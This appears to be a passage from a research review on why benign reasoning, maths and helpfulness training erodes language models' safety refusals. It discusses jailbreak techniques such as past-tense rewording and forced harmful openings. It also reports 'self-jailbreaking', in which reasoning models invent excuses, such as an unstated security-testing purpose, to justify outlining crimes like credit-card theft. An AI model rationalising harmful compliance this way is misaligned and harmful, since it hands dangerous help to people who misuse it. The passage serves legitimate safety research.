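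A model can also refuse after it has begun a harmful response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) takes the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and inserts it partway through a response. The model's activations at this marker clearly separate harmful from harmless content, and the separation gets stronger as a harmful response continues. Inserting the marker also makes the model more likely to stop and refuse. An early search or a long worked solution may therefore get a model past the point where it usually refuses without removing what it needs to refuse later.

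## A broader willingness to comply

A model rewarded only for completing tasks might learn a general tendency to do what it is asked. It could then start to fulfil some harmful requests, even though none appeared in its training. This is the general-compliance hypothesis. In the earlier toy model, where the chance of refusal depends on ah − c, the hypothesis is that training raises c, the general reluctance to refuse, but doesn't change a, the link between recognising harm and refusing.

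### What the hypothesis predicts

The two kinds of damage are easiest to tell apart on prompts that aren't plainly harmful. The table shows refusal rates for the original values (a = 8, c = 4), for a higher c and for a lower a.

| Prompt | Original | More willing to comply (c = 7) | Weaker link to harm (a = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful (h = 1) | 98% | 73% | 73% |
| Borderline (h = 0.5) | 50% | 5% | 18% |
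| Harmless (h = 0) | 1.8% | 0.1% | 1.8% |

A test with only harmful requests can't distinguish the last two columns. A more compliant model would also stop refusing borderline and harmless requests.

A broader willingness to comply would also differ from a change of style. If training has only changed how responses begin, making the model begin in its old way should bring most refusals back. A model that has become more willing to comply should give more harmful answers in any format, and its activations should differ from the original model's before it writes the first word. The search agents in the previous section fit a change of style better, because they still refused under ordinary prompts.

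It is less clear how maths training would raise c, because chat models almost never refuse maths problems. Training would have to reward a related habit, such as persisting with a hard problem instead of giving up, and that habit would have to share internal features with compliance.

### Reasoning that justifies a harmful answer

Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, trained mostly on maths, science or code. They gave each model the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT and fixed the length of its reasoning at 500 tokens. GPT-5 rated each final answer from 1 (no help) to 5, and any answer scoring above 1 counted as harmful. The reasoning models gave harmful answers to between 60 and 95 per cent of the requests, compared with under 5 per cent for the models they were trained from.

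The reasoning often included an excuse for helping. When asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details, s1.1-7B first wrote that this was a serious crime. It then added that the user might be a security professional testing defences, although the user had not said so, and outlined a plan. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. In other cases the excuse was that the request was fictional or hypothetical, that the act might be legal in the user's country, or that answering could do some good.

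The models didn't simply copy these excuses from their training data. The s1.1 models were trained on only 1,000 reasoning examples, in which Yong and Bach didn't find common phrases from the excuses, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical."

GPT-5 also identified the excuses, with 93.9 per cent precision and 93.0 per cent recall against hand labels on 250 responses. Self-jailbreaking accounted for 20 to 60 per cent of the harmful answers, depending on the model. The rest had no such excuse in their reasoning, so they need a different explanation.

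Three of the reasoning models labelled 95 to 99 per cent of the same requests as unsafe when asked directly. This suggests they could still recognise harm. However, every request in the test was harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100 per cent. Yong and Bach report that the reasoning acknowledged the harm in over 85 per cent of self-jailbreaking cases. That figure is less informative than it looks, because their instructions to GPT-5 defined self-jailbreaking as making excuses for a request the model clearly understands to be harmful.

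### Measuring compliance and perceived harm

Yong and Bach looked for a cause inside s1.1-7B, a model that other researchers had made from the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This part of the evidence is therefore about SFT, not reinforcement learning.

Yong and Bach built a compliance direction from the Qwen model's responses to 100 questions from XSTest, a test of needless refusals. They used five pairs of system prompts to instruct the model either to help with everything or to decline everything. They then kept the responses that followed these instructions and took the difference between the two groups' average activations. To build a perceived-harm direction in the same way, they asked the model to classify requests and told it to call them all unsafe or all safe. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, consistent with the earlier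 evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately.

At the last token of a harmful request, before any reasoning, s1.1-7B scored much higher on the compliance direction than the original Qwen model. The gap appeared in the later layers. The general-compliance hypothesis predicts this, but there is a simpler explanation. A chat model is often about to refuse at this point, whereas a reasoning model is about to start reasoning, so s1.1-7B might score higher only because it isn't about to refuse.

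One version of s1.1-7B was trained with some safety examples. It also reasons before answering, but it scored lower on compliance than the ordinary s1.1-7B, so the reasoning format can't explain the whole difference. Measuring the scores on harmless requests too would show how much of the shift is general.

The perceived-harm scores before reasoning are much harder to interpret. Both models appeared to treat the harmful requests as safe when Yong and Bach built the direction from activations on response tokens, but as clearly unsafe when they used prompt tokens instead. We can't tell from this whether reasoning training changed the model's initial perception of harm.

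The changes during reasoning are more reliable, because in the example Yong and Bach examined, perceived harm dropped at the excuses with both versions of the direction. They measured both scores before and after each hand-labelled excuse in 102 responses. They then regenerated the sentence containing the excuse until the excuse was gone, keeping all the earlier reasoning the same.

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
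|---|---|---|
| Excuse for helping | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
| Regenerated sentence | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |

This comparison is strong evidence that the excuses themselves shift the activations, but it doesn't measure how often the model would have refused if the excuse had been removed.

The steering test comes closer to that. Yong and Bach added the perceived-harm direction to the activations just after an excuse and let the model continue. Without steering, about 90 per cent of the answers scored 3, meaning an accurate outline with some specific details. Stronger steering made the model refuse more often, and subtracting the compliance direction had a similar effect. Steering with either direction can restore refusals after an excuse, but strong steering can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Repeating the test on harmless prompts, or with a random direction, would show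 how specific the effect is.

### Fifty safety examples

Yong and Bach also retrained s1.1-7B from the original Qwen model, adding 50 safety examples to the 1,000 reasoning examples. In each safety example, the reasoning recalled a usage policy, explained how the request broke it and ended in a refusal. They repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The table shows harmful-answer rates.

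| Test | s1.1-7B | Llama | s1.1-7B with 50 safety examples | Llama with 50 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, plain requests | 80.2% | 81.7% | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| Reworded in the past tense | 88.6% | 89.4% | 16.8% | 17.2% |
| Response forced to begin harmfully | 92.1% | 93.8% | 14.6% | 14.4% |
| Wild Jailbreak | 90.7% | 94.1% | 19.7% | 24.6% |

The Qwen model gave safe answers to just over 95 per cent of plain requests and lost no reasoning ability on maths and science tests. Jailbreaks still worked much more often than plain requests. A comparison model trained on 1,000 safety examples did only slightly better than the Llama model trained on 50. It gave unsafe answers to 7.8 per cent of plain requests and 21.4 per cent of Wild Jailbreak prompts. More examples of the same kind therefore seem to add little protection against jailbreaks.

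About 37 per cent of the retrained Qwen model's safe responses still contained an excuse for complying in the reasoning, but the model refused anyway. An excuse is therefore not enough to produce a harmful answer, which fits Yong and Bach's view that reasoning training also makes the model more compliant in general.

But the examples may also have worked by changing how the reasoning begins. In the published examples, s1.1-7B often starts by describing the harmful task as something it needs to do, whereas the retrained model starts by noting that the user is asking for it. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi found that this difference could decide whether a reasoning model complied. Starting the retrained model's reasoning in the original style would help separate the two explanations.

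A developer who includes such examples is no longer training on benign data alone. But the result still suggests that protection takes few examples, at least in supervised training. The examples were part of the training from the start, so the experiment doesn't show that 50 examples would repair a model afterwards.

### The two models trained only by reinforcement learning

Yong and Bach list two of their nine models, UniReason and Nemotron, as trained only by reinforcement learning. Their chart places both between 60 and 95 per cent, but they don't give exact rates. The history of the two models makes it unlikely that benign-only RL produced these rates in chat models that had nearly always refused. If it had, the no-gradient argument would be seriously weakened.

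Nvidia trained Nemotron from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Yong and Bach acknowledge this in a footnote, but they measure the change from the chat model they place before the imitation stage. The other models in their test that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 also gave harmful answers to at least 60 per cent of requests without further reinforcement learning, so the imitation stage could account for all of Nemotron's rise in harmful answers.

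UniReason comes from *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), in which Huan, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 maths problems using GRPO with no KL penalty. Over 140 steps, the training raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 13.0 to 55.7 per cent. But Qwen3-14B-Base is a pretrained model, not a chat model, so it had not been trained to refuse requests and the maths training had no such habit to remove. Yong and Bach give UniReason's starting model only as "Qwen3". A harmful-answer rate below 5 per cent would be surprisingly low for a pretrained model, so they may have compared UniReason with the chat version.

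Huan and colleagues' measurements suggest that UniReason stayed close to its starting model. Its KL divergence from that model was 0.084 on maths problems and only 0.019 on instruction-following prompts. For one of their SFT models, trained on the same problems, the figures were 0.372 and 0.283. UniReason may therefore have inherited most of its willingness to answer harmful requests, although a low average could hide a larger change on harmful prompts. Giving the same harmful requests to the base model, UniReason and the two SFT models would be a good test, because all three trained models started from that base model.

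UniReason shows that a model can self-jailbreak without imitating another model's reasoning. In one response, it described modifying a pistol to fire silently as often illegal, then gave instructions "for educational and theoretical purposes". Reinforcement learning may have encouraged this behavior, or the model may have learned it in pretraining.

The same problem with starting points affects at least one of the SFT models. According to Huan and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs was built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That base model gave harmful answers to about 60 per cent of requests in Cho and colleagues' tests. The s1.1 models are better evidence that SFT removes refusals, because they started from chat models.

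### Why the results differ from those of Cho and colleagues

Cho and colleagues tested three RLVR runs that started from chat models. The harmful-answer rate rose by 0.6 to 4.0 percentage points in these runs, compared with at least 55 points in Yong and Bach's study. Differences in how the two teams measured harm could explain some of this gap.

Their judges had different thresholds. Cho and colleagues' classifier ignores vague or very short answers, while Yong and Bach count an answer as harmful if it contains a single useful detail or some vague general guidance. The 500-token setting could also matter, because stopping the reasoning early might force an answer before the model has reconsidered, or might leave less room for excuses. The setting probably affects reasoning models more than the chat models they started from, so it could distort the comparison in either direction.

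Both teams tested s1.1-32B, so its results give a rough idea of how much the setup matters. Its harmful-answer rate rose from 9.8 to 44.1 per cent in Cho and colleagues' tests, and from under 5 to at least 60 per cent in Yong and Bach's. If Yong and Bach's setup magnifies every change in log-odds by the same proportion, Cho and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter RLVR model, which rose from 9.8 to 13.8 per cent, would instead rise from 5 per cent to between 9 and 14 per cent. This rough estimate is far below 60 per cent, so measurement alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The starting models and the earlier SFT probably matter much more.

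### Forgetting, longer reasoning and distance from the request

Even for the s1.1 models, a broader willingness to comply is only one possible explanation. Yong and Bach reject simple forgetting because the models still recognise harmful requests, but the models could still have lost the link between recognising harm and refusing, which corresponds to a lower a in the toy model. Supervised training on 1,000 reasoning examples with no refusals could easily weaken that link.

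The same training also damages other skills. By Huan and colleagues' measure, s1.1-7B's average relative loss across four benchmarks of conversation, instruction following, common sense and factual accuracy was about 1.7 times its average relative gain in maths. In their own SFT runs, accuracy at following precise instructions fell from 69.2 to about 42 per cent. A model that gets worse at following harmless instructions doesn't seem to have learned to do whatever it is asked, although it could be more willing to comply while being less able to.

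Longer reasoning could also increase harmful answers without any change in willingness. The responses that Yong and Bach labelled by hand had about 33 sentences of reasoning each. If each sentence had a 2 per cent chance of introducing an excuse, about half of responses that long would contain at least one, compared with a tenth of responses with five sentences. Longer reasoning also gives the model more chances to catch a problem, so it could increase or reduce harmful answers overall.

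Two findings favour this explanation. When Yong and Bach added excuses from s1.1-7B to harmful requests, ordinary chat models, including the original Qwen, became easier to jailbreak, so the excuses have an effect even on a model without reasoning training. Yong and Bach also cite earlier work in which reasoning models became much safer when researchers stopped them from thinking. A general willingness to comply should have remained without the reasoning. However, turning on thinking raised one Qwen3 model's harmful-answer rate by only 9 points in Latif and colleagues' tests, so reasoning alone may not produce rises of 55 points or more.

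A third possibility is that a long chain of reasoning separates the harmful request from the answer, so the model pays less attention to the request. The regenerated sentences are some evidence against this, because they were as far from the request as the excuses they replaced, yet perceived harm hardly changed. But a slow decline over dozens of sentences could be too small to detect in one. A simple test would be to repeat the request just before the final answer and see whether refusals return.

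### Examples of helpful answers in a prompt

Prompting offers another way to see whether a model treats ordinary helpfulness as a reason to comply with everything. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026), Dai and Patel placed up to 128 examples of helpful answers in the conversation before a harmful request. Some were answers to harmless questions and others were answers to harmful ones. The researchers compared three hypotheses:

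- The model learns a general rule that the assistant complies, so only the total number of examples matters.
- Only the harmful examples matter, because the model already answers harmless questions.
- Both kinds matter, but by different amounts, and harmless examples could make harmful compliance either more or less likely.

They used 1,404 harmful requests and tested each with two random selections of examples. In all four chat models, the mix of examples affected compliance even when the total number stayed the same, which rules out the first hypothesis. To choose between the other two, Dai and Patel fitted

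$$\log\frac{P(\text{comply})}{1-P(\text{comply})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(N_h+1) + \beta_2 \log(N_b+1)$$

where N_h and N_b are the numbers of harmful and benign examples. If β₂ is positive, benign examples make the model more likely to comply with a harmful request. The last column converts β₂ into the effect of adding 63 benign examples.

| Model | β₂ | Odds of complying multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
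| Gemma 4 31B | −0.201 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.178 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, final version | −0.012 | 0.95 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.032 | 1.14 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, after SFT only | +0.092 | 1.47 |

The benign examples made Gemma and Llama refuse more often. Dai and Patel suggest that these examples cue the models to act like a helpful and harmless assistant. The examples had no detectable effect on the final OLMo model and only a small effect on gpt-oss-20b.

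In OLMo, benign examples did increase harmful compliance after SFT. The effect disappeared after preference tuning and didn't return after reinforcement learning. Preference tuning may therefore teach a model to keep ordinary helpfulness separate from harmful compliance, but the evidence comes from one model family. Preference tuning also doesn't necessarily make a model safer overall, since the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models gave more harmful answers to plain requests after it.

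Examples in a prompt don't change a model's parameters, so these results don't show what training on harmless tasks does. They do suggest that, in most finished chat models, helpfulness on harmless requests is distinct from willingness to help with harmful ones. If training follows a similar pattern, RL on only harmless tasks may be riskier straight after SFT than after preference tuning. Running the same maths training from both OLMo checkpoints would test this directly.

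### Eagerness to please

If compliance is one general trait, making a model less eager to please should also make it refuse harmful requests more often. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026), Wang, Zou and Wu tested this with supervised fine-tuning of three Qwen3.5 base models on a mixture of flattering answers and ordinary instructions. In some runs, they added an internal feature linked to sycophancy during training and removed it afterwards. They reasoned that the weights would learn less sycophancy if the feature already supplied it.

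In the largest model, this reduced sycophancy by 62.0 per cent relative to ordinary fine-tuning, but refusals of plain harmful requests rose by only 2.1 per cent. In the smallest model, refusals fell. Random directions sometimes improved refusals as much as the sycophancy feature did, so even the small gains may not have come from reduced sycophancy.

The results were different when the researchers added a sentence urging the model to comply. Ordinary fine-tuning on flattering answers then made refusals much less common, and the best version of the intervention recovered about 95 per cent of the loss in the largest model. That figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers selected the versions for this test. Still, eagerness to please seems to affect refusals mainly when the user pushes for an answer. A small increase in general compliance after benign-only RL might likewise appear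 under pressure before it appears on plain requests.

### Rewards for helpfulness

The general-compliance hypothesis is most plausible when the reward measures helpfulness. A maths checker gives a correct answer the same score with or without a warning, but a judge that scores helpfulness may score the answer higher without one. The judge will also usually give a very low score to a refusal of a harmless request.

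Suppose a model produces eight responses to a borderline but harmless question. The judge gives 9 points to each of five full answers, 7 to each of two answers with warnings and 1 to a refusal. Under GRPO, the full answers get an advantage of about +0.58, the answers with warnings −0.19 and the refusal −2.50. The update strongly discourages refusal and slightly discourages caution, and can do so across a wide range of topics. Such questions therefore give training a direct way to raise c, which ordinary maths problems do not.

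In a related argument, Cho and colleagues claim that verifiable rewards make it possible to improve a model's ability without making it less safe, which is difficult with rewards based on human preferences. The claim is reasonable for a maths checker, but they tested no other kind of reward. A preference-based reward could also improve safety if its training data favoured refusals of harmful requests, though RL on only harmless tasks would give it few chances to do so.

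The closest evidence comes from the OLMo 3 base model, which gave harmful answers far more often after RL on general chat than after RL on maths. That fits the hypothesis, but the model had never learned to refuse, and the chat data may have included harmful prompts. Khursheed and colleagues' control, which rewarded helpful answers to harmless requests, is also suggestive, but its training also included plain harmful requests.

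A cleaner experiment would start from a chat model that refuses reliably and train it twice on the same carefully screened harmless prompts. One run would reward answers for meeting requirements that a program can check, such as a specified format, and the other would reward them according to a judge's helpfulness score. Testing both models on harmful, borderline and impossible requests would show whether the model trained for helpfulness had become more compliant in general or had lost only its safety refusals.
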